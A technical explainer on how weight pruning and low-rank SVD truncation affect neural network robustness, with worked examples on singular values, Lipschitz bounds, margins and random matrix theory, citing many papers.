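# Weight Pruning, Low-Rank Truncation and the Robustness of Deep Networks

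## What truncation and pruning remove, and what robustness means

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a prediction by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer has weights, which are numbers that determine what it does. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions or billions of them, until its predictions fit a set of examples. Trained networks usually have more weights than they need, so engineers delete some to save memory and computing time. Pruning sets weights to zero, while low-rank truncation removes the weakest parts of a whole weight matrix.

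Deletion also changes how a network responds to changes in its input, and researchers disagree about whether it makes the network more or less robust. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, suggest that it might help because redundant features may give an attacker more points of entry. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, describe the research on whether a network can be both compressible and robust as equivocal.

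### Layers and their singular components

A standard layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without a nonlinear function between them, successive matrices could be replaced by a single matrix. The last matrix produces one score, or logit, for each possible class, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, fit the same description once the filters are laid out as the rows of a matrix. Transformers, the design behind current language models, have several weight matrices in each layer.

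The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component has an input direction v, an output direction u and a non-negative gain σ, called the singular value. It takes the part of the input that lies along v, multiplies it by σ and produces the result along u. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, the largest singular value comes first.

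The 2 by 2 matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) sends the input (1, 1) to (4, 4), which is four times as long, and the input (1, −1) to (2, −2), which is twice as long. Its singular values are therefore 4 and 2. Every other input is a mixture of these two directions. For example, (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so the matrix sends it to (2, 2) plus (1, −1), which is (3, 1). The input and output directions are the same here only because the matrix is symmetric.

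The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. A rank-k approximation keeps the k components with the largest singular values and deletes the rest, which are called minor singular components or, in *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023), "higher-order components". Reducing the example matrix to rank 1 makes all four entries equal 2. The matrix still maps (1, 1) to (4, 4), but it now maps (1, −1) to (0, 0).

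A theorem published by Carl Eckart and Gale Young in 1936, and later generalised by Leon Mirsky, shows that no matrix of rank k or less is closer to W than the truncated matrix. This holds whether the difference is measured by its spectral norm (its largest singular value) or its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared singular values). The spectral error is the largest singular value deleted, which is 2 in the example. The rank-1 version keeps 16/20, or 80 percent, of the original's squared Frobenius norm.

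The theorem guarantees that the truncated matrix is as close as possible to the original, but a close matrix can still give different predictions. Suppose the two outputs in the example are the logits for "cat" and "dog". The original matrix favours "cat" whenever the first input number is larger than the second. After truncation the two logits are equal for every input, so the closest rank-1 matrix keeps 80 percent of the original but cannot tell the two classes apart. If every input lay along (1, 1), the same truncation would change no output. Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, objected that plain SVD compression minimises the error in the weights without regard to how much each weight matters for the task. Activation-weighted truncation, which ranks directions by their effect on the inputs a layer receives, is one response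 to this objection.

Truncation does not always save space, either. *Compressing What Matters* (Ntovas, Doumanoglou and colleagues, 2026) notes that storing an m by n matrix as two factors of rank k takes k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, this saves space only below rank 500. Deleting the smallest 100 components therefore saves no storage, though it may well change the network's behaviour.

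### Truncation, low-rank training and pruning

Pruning the two smallest weights of the example matrix gives the rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the rank is still 2. Truncation, by contrast, changed all four entries without setting any to zero, and reduced the rank to 1.

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. Cheng and colleagues define it as minimising the training loss while allowing at most k non-zero weights. Solving that problem exactly is impractical for a large network, so methods used in practice score the weights by some rule. The simplest rule is to remove the weights with the smallest magnitude. The resulting zeros are scattered, so they speed up computation only with special hardware or software. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters, attention heads or layers, leaving a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on any machine. Semi-structured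 pruning is a compromise that requires, for instance, at least two zeros in every four consecutive weights.

*Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) describes a form of low-rank training in which a layer stores its matrix as a product USVᵀ, where S is a small r by r matrix, and training updates only the three factors. The full matrix never exists, so nothing is deleted from it. This matters for robustness because truncation leaves the surviving singular values exactly as ordinary training set them, whereas low-rank training sets all of them under the constraint and they may come out much larger or smaller, so a result about one method is not evidence about the other. *SLORR* (González-Martínez and Liu, 2026) also treats low-rank training as fundamentally different from its own intermediate approach, which trains full matrices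 with a penalty that favours a few dominant singular values and truncates them afterwards.

| Operation | What it removes | When | Does retraining follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Minor singular components | After training | Not unless stated; compression work often adds it |
| Low-rank training | Nothing; the rank is low throughout | During training | No separate step |
| Unstructured pruning | Individual weights | Usually after training, sometimes before or during | Traditionally yes; often no for large language models |
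| Structured pruning | Neurons, filters, heads or layers | Usually after training, sometimes before or during | Often, because the accuracy loss tends to be larger |

Retraining can hide most of the effect of a deletion. Hsu and colleagues kept 33 percent of the ranks in the transformer layers of BERT, a language model from 2018. Its average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, fell from 84.1 to 42.9. Further training on the same tasks brought it back to 80.1. Someone who tested only the final model would think the truncation had done little damage. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) describes this sequence of full training, truncation and fine-tuning as common.

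Pruning has a similar history. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, describe the classical procedure as pretraining, pruning and fine-tuning. According to *PermLLM* (2025), structured pruning requires retraining because it lowers accuracy. Retraining large language models is expensive, so many researchers skip it. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, argue that they don't need to skip it. They removed half the weights of LLaMA-3-8B and measured a perplexity of 9.14 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). They then adjusted the remaining weights, one block of layers at a time, to reproduce the original model's internal signals, and perplexity fell to 7.68.

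Most of the methods in the survey by Piras and colleagues train on attacked inputs, which is itself the standard defence against attack. Any robustness in the final network may therefore come entirely from that training rather than from the pruning.

### Four tests of robustness

A network is robust to a change in its input if its predictions stay correct when the right answer has not changed. The mildest test adds random noise that does not depend on the network. The tester draws an independent random number for each pixel, usually from a Gaussian distribution of chosen width, and measures accuracy on the noisy images.

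Common corruptions imitate defects in real photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, including motion blur, frost, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. The test is meant for networks that did not train on these corruptions, but many recent models did. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found similar blur, noise and compression artefacts in the huge web collections on which many vision models now train, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the corruptions. The original test is still valid for a network trained only on ImageNet.

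To construct an adversarial perturbation, an attacker looks for the change a to the input that makes the network's loss as large as possible while its size ‖a‖ₚ stays within a limit δ. The limit applies to the change in each pixel when p = ∞ and to the overall length of the change when p = 2. Projected gradient descent, a widely used method, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and brings the perturbation back within the limit if it exceeds δ. An attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists, so a weak attack makes a network look safer than it is. Piras and colleagues consider any single attack an unreliable test and point to AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning.

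In natural distribution shift, the test images are collected differently from the training images, without any tampering. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used test sets including ImageNetV2, a new reproduction of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. For language models, a change of wording can play a similar role. Sharma and colleagues count a model as robust on a question only if it answers every paraphrase correctly.

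A gain on one of these tests may not carry over to another. Accuracy under noise or corruption is an average, while an adversarial test searches for the worst case. A network can become more robust to perturbations in almost every direction and still be vulnerable in one, which is enough for an attack to succeed. The next section connects this to singular values. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that networks can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Natural shift differs even more, since a new scene or an unfamiliar type of object is not a small change to an old picture.

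Taori and colleagues tested whether ImageNet models that did better than expected on synthetic tests also did better than expected on ImageNetV2. Across 204 models, the correlation was weak for image corruptions (0.24) and close to zero for adversarial attacks (−0.05).

Defences against adversarial attacks sometimes also protect a network against other changes to its input. Hendrycks and Dietterich examined adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already defeated with stronger attacks, and found that it still made ordinary small perturbations flip a network's predictions 41 percent less often. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that training against attacks can weaken a network under distribution shift, but that adversarial perturbations help in specific regimes. Because the effects vary, each kind of robustness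 needs to be tested separately.

### Accuracy, ratio and drop

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the same inputs are perturbed. Many studies combine the two, either as a ratio (robust divided by clean) or as an accuracy drop (clean minus robust). Barsbey and colleagues similarly subtract the loss on clean inputs from the loss under attack.

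Both combinations can mislead when an intervention damages clean accuracy, as deletion often does. Consider invented figures for a network before and after truncation:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Accuracy drop | 40 points | 25 points |
| Ratio | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The drop shrinks by 15 points and the ratio rises, even though the truncated network is worse on both clean and perturbed inputs. At the extreme, a network that gives the same answer to every input has a drop of zero and a perfect ratio of 1.

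Judging robustness by the increase in error under corruption can also make a better network look less robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, an early image network, with the later ResNet-50, on scales where AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 for error on corrupted images, a clear improvement, but 105 for the increase in error, slightly worse than AlexNet. ResNet-50 was more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, but its accuracy had further to fall because it started higher.

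The drop is still informative about sensitivity. Taori and colleagues worried about the opposite mistake, calling a network robust merely because it is more accurate overall. They define effective robustness as a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy under shift expected of ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. They also require positive relative robustness, meaning that the intervention must raise the model's own accuracy under shift. The invented network fails this second requirement by 5 points, and real networks have failed it too. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness for models of the ResNet-50 design was −8.5 points.

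If we delete minor singular components, individual weights or whole filters from a trained network and change nothing else, does the reduced network have higher robust accuracy than the original at the same noise level, corruption severity or attack budget, and how much clean accuracy does it lose? If the network is retrained after deletion, or was low-rank from the start, a fair comparison uses a full network that received equivalent training.

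## How removing small singular values changes the response to a perturbation

For a single layer, we can calculate the effect of truncation exactly. Truncation reduces the layer's average response to random noise but leaves its response to the worst perturbation unchanged. The effect on a whole network is harder to predict because it also depends on where the data lie, how successive layers interact and how large each prediction's margin is.

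### Worst-case and average gain

Suppose a perturbation a changes a layer's input from x to x + a. Before the nonlinear function, the layer's result changes by Wa, whatever x is. The squared length of that change is a sum over the singular components:

‖Wa‖² = σ₁²(v₁·a)² + σ₂²(v₂·a)² + …

Here v₁·a is the part of the perturbation that lies along the first input direction. The gain is the length of Wa divided by the length of a. It is largest when a lies entirely along v₁, when it equals the spectral norm σ₁. Truncation keeps this component, so an attacker who could exploit it before can still do so afterwards.

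If the n entries of a random noise vector are independent and have the same variance, each input direction receives on average 1/n of the noise's squared length. The average squared gain is therefore (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/n, the squared Frobenius norm divided by n. Its square root is the root-mean-square gain, and every component we delete lowers it.

Suppose a 100 by 100 layer has singular values 10, 5 and ninety-eight 1s. Random noise of length 1 has an average squared length of 0.01 along each input direction. The largest singular value therefore contributes 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the average squared output, the second contributes 0.25, and the other ninety-eight contribute 0.98. The total is 2.23, so the root-mean-square gain is 1.49. Cutting the layer to rank 2 reduces the total to 1.25 and the gain to 1.12, which is a quarter lower. The worst-case gain stays at 10.

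Whether noise matters depends on how large it is next to the signal. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, define noise sensitivity as the average squared change that Gaussian noise causes in the output, divided by the squared length of the clean output. They proved that for a matrix it is exactly ‖W‖F²‖x‖²/‖Wx‖², where ‖W‖F is the Frobenius norm. Noise therefore does least harm to the inputs that the layer amplifies most. For noise a tenth as long as the input, the same calculation gives these results for the example layer:

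| Direction of the clean input | Output noise relative to signal, full layer | After cutting to rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First (gain 10) | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Second (gain 5) | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Any of the other 98 (gain 1) | 14.9% | No signal left |

The last row shows the drawback of truncation, which is that it completely removes an input along a minor direction that the full layer would pass on, though with a fair amount of noise.

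Average and worst-case behaviour differ greatly in high dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be roughly √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's prediction, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly.

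Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker limited to a random subspace of the input, and found that the factor drops to √(d/m) for a subspace of m dimensions. An attacker with a random 1 percent of the directions therefore needs a perturbation only about 10 times the minimum length. Truncation also limits the directions that have any effect, but it keeps the ones that the layer amplifies most rather than a random set, so we should not expect even this tenfold protection from it.

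A ReLU after the layer cannot increase the worst-case gain, because it never enlarges the difference between two numbers. In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) used this link between singular values and perturbations to study adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs. They found that stronger adversarial training generally made the singular values within a layer more equal in a 56-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10. Truncation can make them less equal. In the example layer, it raises the standard deviation of the singular values from 0.98 to 1.11, because it sets the small values to zero and leaves the large ones unchanged.

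### Where the data and the noise lie

The worst-case gain describes the length of a layer's whole output, but a prediction depends only on the differences between logits. Truncation can therefore move a decision boundary away from an input even when the worst-case gain stays the same.

Suppose a classifier's weight matrix has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For an input (x₁, x₂), its two logits are 2x₁ and x₂, and it predicts the first class whenever 2x₁ is larger. The input (1, 0) belongs to the first class and lies 0.89 from the decision boundary. If we remove the smaller singular value, the logits become 2x₁ and 0, and the distance grows to 1, because a perturbation can no longer raise the second logit and can change the prediction only by lowering the first. Truncation also changes the prediction for the input (1, 3) from the second class to the first, because the second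 logit drops from 3 to 0 while the first stays at 2.

The same holds for any linear classifier. Truncation removes an input's component along the deleted directions, whether that component is noise or the feature that identifies the class. If the input has no such component, its logits stay the same and its distance from the decision boundary cannot shrink.

Real images come fairly close to the favourable case. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 98 directions account for 90 percent of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 86 directions account for 90 percent in MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The remaining 10 percent of the variance may still contain some of the information that distinguishes the classes.

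Melamed and colleagues also explain why a network responds to directions absent from its training data. They studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained on data that lie exactly within a subspace. Training changes the first-layer weights only along directions in that subspace. In the other directions, the weights keep their random starting values, so they still transmit perturbations. If half the neurons are active and 97 percent of the directions lie outside the subspace, their theorem implies a gain of at least about 0.49 in those directions, with high probability. They also proved that a small perturbation outside the subspace can change the prediction, provided there are far more directions outside it than neurons.

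In that setting, the response outside the data is left over from the random initial weights and contains no information about the classes, so we could remove it without reducing accuracy. Truncation would do this if training had made the useful components clearly larger than the leftover ones, but the theorem does not guarantee that. Melamed and colleagues studied two remedies, smaller initial weights and a penalty on large weights, which shrink the leftover components whether or not they are smaller than the useful ones.

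Ranking directions by singular value can also fail in a layer with no random leftovers, because singular values don't reflect how large the inputs are along each direction. If typical inputs have a length of 0.5 along a direction with gain 10 and a length of 20 along a direction with gain 1, the first direction contributes 5 to the output and the second contributes 20, but truncation removes the second one first. Activation-weighted truncation is designed to avoid this mistake.

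*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that the direction of noise matters as well as its size. The researchers treated each image as a matrix of pixels with its own singular components, most of them small. They added several types of noise with equal energy. One type changed only the image's singular values, so it stayed within the image's existing row and column directions. The others added independent noise to every pixel, or a random offset to whole rows or columns.

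Noise that stayed within the image's own directions did much less damage than pixel noise to a pretrained ResNet56 on CIFAR-10. It also did less damage to small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. All these networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its values across a batch of examples. Soleymani and colleagues argue that pixel noise does more damage because it turns a nearly low-rank image into a full-rank one, and normalisation can amplify the new directions from layer to layer.

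Increased rank cannot fully explain these failures, because row and column noise often left the image's measured rank unchanged or lowered it, but still caused earlier failures than noise within the image's own directions. Adding noise outside those directions seems to matter more than raising the rank. When Soleymani and colleagues trained matching networks without batch normalisation, accuracy usually declined more gradually as the noise grew, whereas the normalised networks often stayed accurate at low noise and then failed abruptly.

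These results support the idea that noise outside the structure of the data is especially harmful, but they do not show whether truncation reduces that harm, because Soleymani and colleagues changed the images and not the weights. The row and column directions of an image also differ between images, while truncation removes the same input directions for every image.

### Several layers in a row

When one layer follows another, their worst-case gains can multiply. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) uses this to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. For a plain chain of layers with ReLU between them, the constant is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. Ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, give a bound of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Truncation doesn't change this bound because it leaves every layer's spectral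 norm the same.

Truncation can still change the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ alone, and the second layer leaves x₁ alone and doubles x₂. The product bound is 4, but together the layers double both coordinates, so the true gain is 2. If we truncate each layer to rank 1, the first deletes x₂, which the second would have doubled, and the second deletes x₁, which the first had doubled. The output is then always zero, so the true gain is 0, while the bound is still 4.

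*Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) points out that the bound is accurate only when the layers' strongest directions line up. The bound also covers every possible input, although data occupy only a small part of the input space. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the product as arguably the most popular bound for large networks because it is easy to compute, but notes that it ignores the limits on the slope of activation functions such as ReLU.

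Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how loose the product bound is by comparing it with a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, calculated from the network's largest gain at any training example. For ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Computing the true constant is intractable for large networks, so they checked a small two-dimensional problem where dense sampling was possible. There the lower limit was 136, the upper bound was 389 and the sampled estimate was 144. The lower limit seems to be the better guide to how a network behaves near its data.

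Normalisation layers can also amplify small differences. Soleymani and colleagues proved that a deep batch-normalised network can have a worst-case gain that grows exponentially with depth even if every singular value of every weight matrix is 1. But when they compared randomly chosen pairs of nearby inputs, even the 95th percentile of the gain barely changed as they added layers.

Arora and colleagues found that a trained network can suppress random noise. They trained VGG-19, a convolutional image network, on CIFAR-10 and injected Gaussian noise at various depths, with a tenth of the norm of that layer's input. The relative error shrank rapidly as the signal passed through later layers, a property they call noise stability. To explain it, they measured each layer's "cushion", which is large when the layer amplifies real inputs much more than random noise. Training increased the cushions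 considerably, especially from the eighth layer on. In AlexNet, cushions were smaller after training on randomly shuffled labels than after training on the correct ones.

Later layers may not suppress truncation error as they do random noise, because deleting a component changes the output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input. If a later layer amplifies that direction, the error grows. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by using a different compression method, which replaces each matrix with a combination of random matrices so that the error resembles Gaussian noise. For plain truncation, they had to assume that every later layer amplifies the error as much as possible.

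The estimates also suggest that some layers tolerate compression much better than others. If constants and factors that depend on depth are ignored, the analysis could describe several later layers of VGG-19 with 1 to 3 percent of their original number of parameters. For two early layers, it required more than four times the original number, so it gave no reason to think those layers were compressible.

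*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) studies noise stability in attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words. It uses a related definition of stability, the average product of a layer's outputs on two random inputs with correlation ρ. Stability is proportional to ρ when the matrix that compares words is a random low-rank matrix of a particular symmetric form, and also when it is the identity matrix, which has full rank. Stability is lower when the matrix is random and unstructured, because noise can make a word attend to a different word altogether. The difference therefore depends on the structure of the matrix, and low rank alone does not explain it.

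### Why truncation can increase gain in a residual block

Most modern image networks and transformers contain residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output. Without the nonlinear function, such a block computes x + Wx, so its gain depends on I + W, where I is the identity matrix. A component of W can cancel part of the input, and deleting such a component makes the block more sensitive.

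Let W have −1.5 and −0.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are the absolute values of these entries, 1.5 and 0.9. The full block multiplies x₁ by −0.5 and x₂ by 0.1, so its worst-case gain is 0.5. If we delete the component with singular value 0.9, the block still multiplies x₁ by −0.5 but leaves x₂ unchanged, so its worst-case gain rises to 1.

Truncation also raises the average gain. For random noise, the block's root-mean-square gain increases from 0.36 to 0.79, although truncation always reduces the Frobenius norm of W. The calculation for a single layer therefore does not carry over to a network with residual connections, even for random noise.

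The standard bound does not reflect this either. Cisse and colleagues show that when a network adds two signals, the Lipschitz constant of the sum is at most the sum of their Lipschitz constants. For this block, the bound is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 before and after truncation. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average of the signals, with weights that sum to 1.

Transformers may have no finite Lipschitz bound. Standard attention multiplies its input by functions of that same input, so its gain can grow without limit as the input grows. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review modified forms of attention that have a finite Lipschitz constant. They know of no transformer guaranteed to withstand perturbations as large as convolutional networks can.

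### Margins and guaranteed safe distances

Another approach treats truncation itself as a perturbation of the network's function instead of its input. Suppose truncation moves every logit for a given input by at most d. The winning logit can fall by at most d and the runner-up can rise by at most d, so the margin m between them shrinks by at most 2d. If m is larger than 2d, the prediction on the unaltered input cannot change.

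To use this rule, we need a value for d. Truncating one layer changes its output by at most the largest deleted singular value times the length of the layer's input. Each later layer can multiply that error by at most its spectral norm. Arora and colleagues use this reasoning to choose a threshold for deleting components in every layer so that the total error stays within the margin. Because this reasoning uses the worst case at every layer, the threshold is usually much stricter than necessary.

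*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) gives a similar bound for changing all the layers of a ReLU network at once. The bound applies when the spectral norm of the change to each matrix is at most 1/k of the spectral norm of the original matrix, where k is the number of layers. In the 100 by 100 example, the largest deleted singular value is a tenth of the largest one kept, so the bound would cover a network of up to ten such layers.

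We could also measure how far the logits move on a set of test inputs, which gives a more realistic d but no guarantee for other inputs. The next section describes a pruning certificate that uses random-matrix theory to address the same problem.

Keeping clean predictions the same is not enough to make a network more robust. For that, we need to know how far an input can move before its prediction changes. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, calculated a guaranteed safe distance from the margin and the Lipschitz constant. Let L be the most that any one logit can change per unit of change in the input. A perturbation of length r can lower the winning logit by at most Lr and raise any other by at most Lr, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Lr. The prediction therefore holds for every perturbation shorter than

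m/(2L).

If L instead limits the Euclidean length of the change in the logit vector, the guaranteed distance is m/(√2·L), as Brau and colleagues explain. The guarantee is only that the prediction will not change within this distance, so a wrong prediction with a large margin stays wrong throughout it.

After truncation, the margin may be as small as m − 2d, and L may have a new value L′. The guaranteed distance becomes

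(m − 2d)/(2L′).

This is larger than m/(2L) only if L has fallen by more than the fraction 2d/m. Suppose m = 4, d = 0.5 and L = 1. The original safe distance is 2. Truncation may reduce the margin to 3, so L must fall by more than 25 percent for the guarantee to improve:

| L after truncation | Guaranteed safe distance (2 before truncation) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 |
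| 0.60 | 2.50 |

These figures are for the worst case, in which truncation reduces the margin as much as d allows. For some inputs, truncation will reduce the margin by less or even widen it, so it is worth measuring the new margin directly.

If we take L from the product of spectral norms, truncation never lowers it, so only the first row of the table applies, and the guaranteed distance can grow only for inputs whose margin widens. An unchanged guarantee doesn't show that truncation had no effect, because the actual distance to the boundary may still grow. In the two-logit classifier above, the actual distance for the input (1, 0) rose from 0.89 to 1, while the guarantee based on the spectral norm stayed at 0.71.

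### Why a smaller Lipschitz constant may mean nothing

A network's Lipschitz constant can also fall without any change in its robustness. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that dividing all of a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a network whose constant is 1. The largest logit is still the largest for every input, so the two networks make the same decisions and are equally vulnerable to attack.

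Shrinking the weights can have the same effect. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies its output by that number, and the next ReLU passes the factor on. If we halve the weights in each of three layers, every logit shrinks to an eighth of its original value. A margin m of 4 then falls to 0.5 and a constant L of 1 falls to 0.125, so the guaranteed distance m/(2L) is still 2. In a network with biases, we would have to rescale the biases to match, or the decisions might change.

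The norm of a single layer is even less informative. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses the same property of ReLU to make the spectral norms of all the layers equal without changing the network's output. For example, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every input's score unchanged. If batch normalisation follows a layer, shrinking that layer's weights may not even change the logits, because the normalisation scales its output back up.

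Truncation alone does not shrink a network uniformly, but retraining and low-rank training can. The Lipschitz bounds for compressible networks in a later section therefore also require comparing margins.

Margins and sensitivity often change together. When Wen and colleagues increased the strength of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, perturbations changed the network's outputs less, but the margins on test images also moved closer to zero. Accuracy under attack rose, while clean accuracy fell. A large margin also doesn't show that a network is robust if its Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues note that an ordinary network may have a much larger margin than a Lipschitz-constrained one, yet a far smaller perturbation may be enough to change its prediction.

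## Separating noise from learned structure with random matrix theory

Some of a trained layer's response may be left over from its random starting weights. Truncation could remove this part safely if it lay in the minor singular components. Random matrix theory predicts the singular values of large matrices with random entries, so we can use it to estimate which components might be noise.

In the standard model, a trained weight matrix is the sum W = S + R, where S is a low-rank matrix containing what the network has learned and R is a random matrix whose entries are independent with mean zero. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* that the randomness in R can come not only from the starting weights but also from noisy training data and the random batch of examples used in each training step.

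### The Marchenko-Pastur edge

In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed that the singular values of a large random matrix fill a predictable range. Take a matrix with n rows and m columns, where m is no larger than n, and suppose its entries are independent with mean zero and equal variance. Let q = m/n, and let σ² be n times the variance of one entry. As the matrix grows, the density of its singular values x approaches

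g(x) = √((x² − a²)(b² − x²)) / (πqσ²x)

between a = σ(1 − √q) and b = σ(1 + √q), and zero elsewhere. The upper limit b is the Marchenko-Pastur edge. The entries need not be Gaussian. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses this law for trained networks because their weight matrices are rarely symmetric, which rules out the better-known semicircle law.

Suppose a layer has 3,072 inputs, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, and 1,024 outputs. Glorot initialisation, a common rule for setting starting weights, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the total number of inputs and outputs, or 2/4,096. Then σ² = 3,072 × 2/4,096 = 1.5 and q = 1/3, so the edge is √1.5 × (1 + √(1/3)) = 1.93 and the lower limit is 0.52. Before training, the layer therefore stretches some directions almost four times as much as others.

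Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, trained a network whose first layer has this size and starting rule. After training, a Marchenko-Pastur curve still fitted the bulk of the layer's singular values, with an edge at about 2, but a minority had moved well above that edge. Under the model, noise alone would not produce those values, so they must reflect structure.

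### How noise distorts the structured part

A value below the edge is harder to interpret, because adding R to S also changes the components of S. Noise pushes the large singular values upwards, an effect called level repulsion. If γ is a singular value of W above the edge, the corresponding singular value θ of S is approximately

θ = (σ/√2) √(c + √(c² − 4q)), where c = (γ/σ)² − q − 1.

This is the form given by Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, who take it from earlier work on low-rank matrices with added noise. For the example layer, it gives these corrections:

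| Singular value in W | Estimated singular value in S |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.90 |
| 3 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 1.22 |
| 1.93 (the edge) | 0.93 |

The correction is small for the largest singular values and large near the edge. The last row also shows a limit of the method. A structured component with a singular value below 0.93 produces no value above the edge, and in a very large matrix no single observed direction reveals it. Truncating at the edge would delete this component along with the noise, even if the model described the layer perfectly.

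Noise also tilts the directions that survive. Nishikawa and colleagues added noise with σ = 1 and q = 1/2 to a structured matrix with singular values 3 and 2, then compared the true output directions with the observed ones. The squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.94 for the larger component and 0.86 for the smaller. Truncation does not correct this tilt, so it does not recover S exactly.

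### Testing singular vectors for randomness

Singular vectors also help separate noise from learned structure. If a singular vector of a large random matrix has m entries, they look like draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, known in this context as the Porter-Thomas distribution. A vector concentrated on a few neurons does not fit this distribution.

Staats and colleagues used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to measure how far the entries of each singular vector depart from the distribution expected for a random vector. The test finds the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. They converted each gap to a p-value, the share of random vectors with a gap at least as large. Singular vectors have a fixed length, so their entries are not fully independent and the standard tables for the test do not apply. Staats and colleagues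 instead simulated 50,000 random vectors of fixed length to estimate the expected gaps. They then averaged the p-values over 15 neighbouring singular vectors. For a random matrix, these averages stay near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

In the first layer of the network trained on correct labels, the average p-value fell more than two standard deviations below the random level for singular values above 2.3. These values made up 14.3 percent of the total. The 2.3 boundary is close to the fitted edge of about 2, so the two methods roughly agree.

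Vectors with small singular values looked random, and some matched the expected distribution even more closely than random vectors do. The researchers' explanation is that singular vectors must be perpendicular to one another, so a few structured vectors constrain the rest. They reproduced the effect by adding a rank-10 matrix to a random one, which raised the average p-value to 0.71.

However, passing this test does not prove that a vector carries no information. The test depends only on how the entries are distributed, not on which neuron each entry belongs to. Shuffling a vector's entries would leave the p-value unchanged but make the vector respond to a different pattern.

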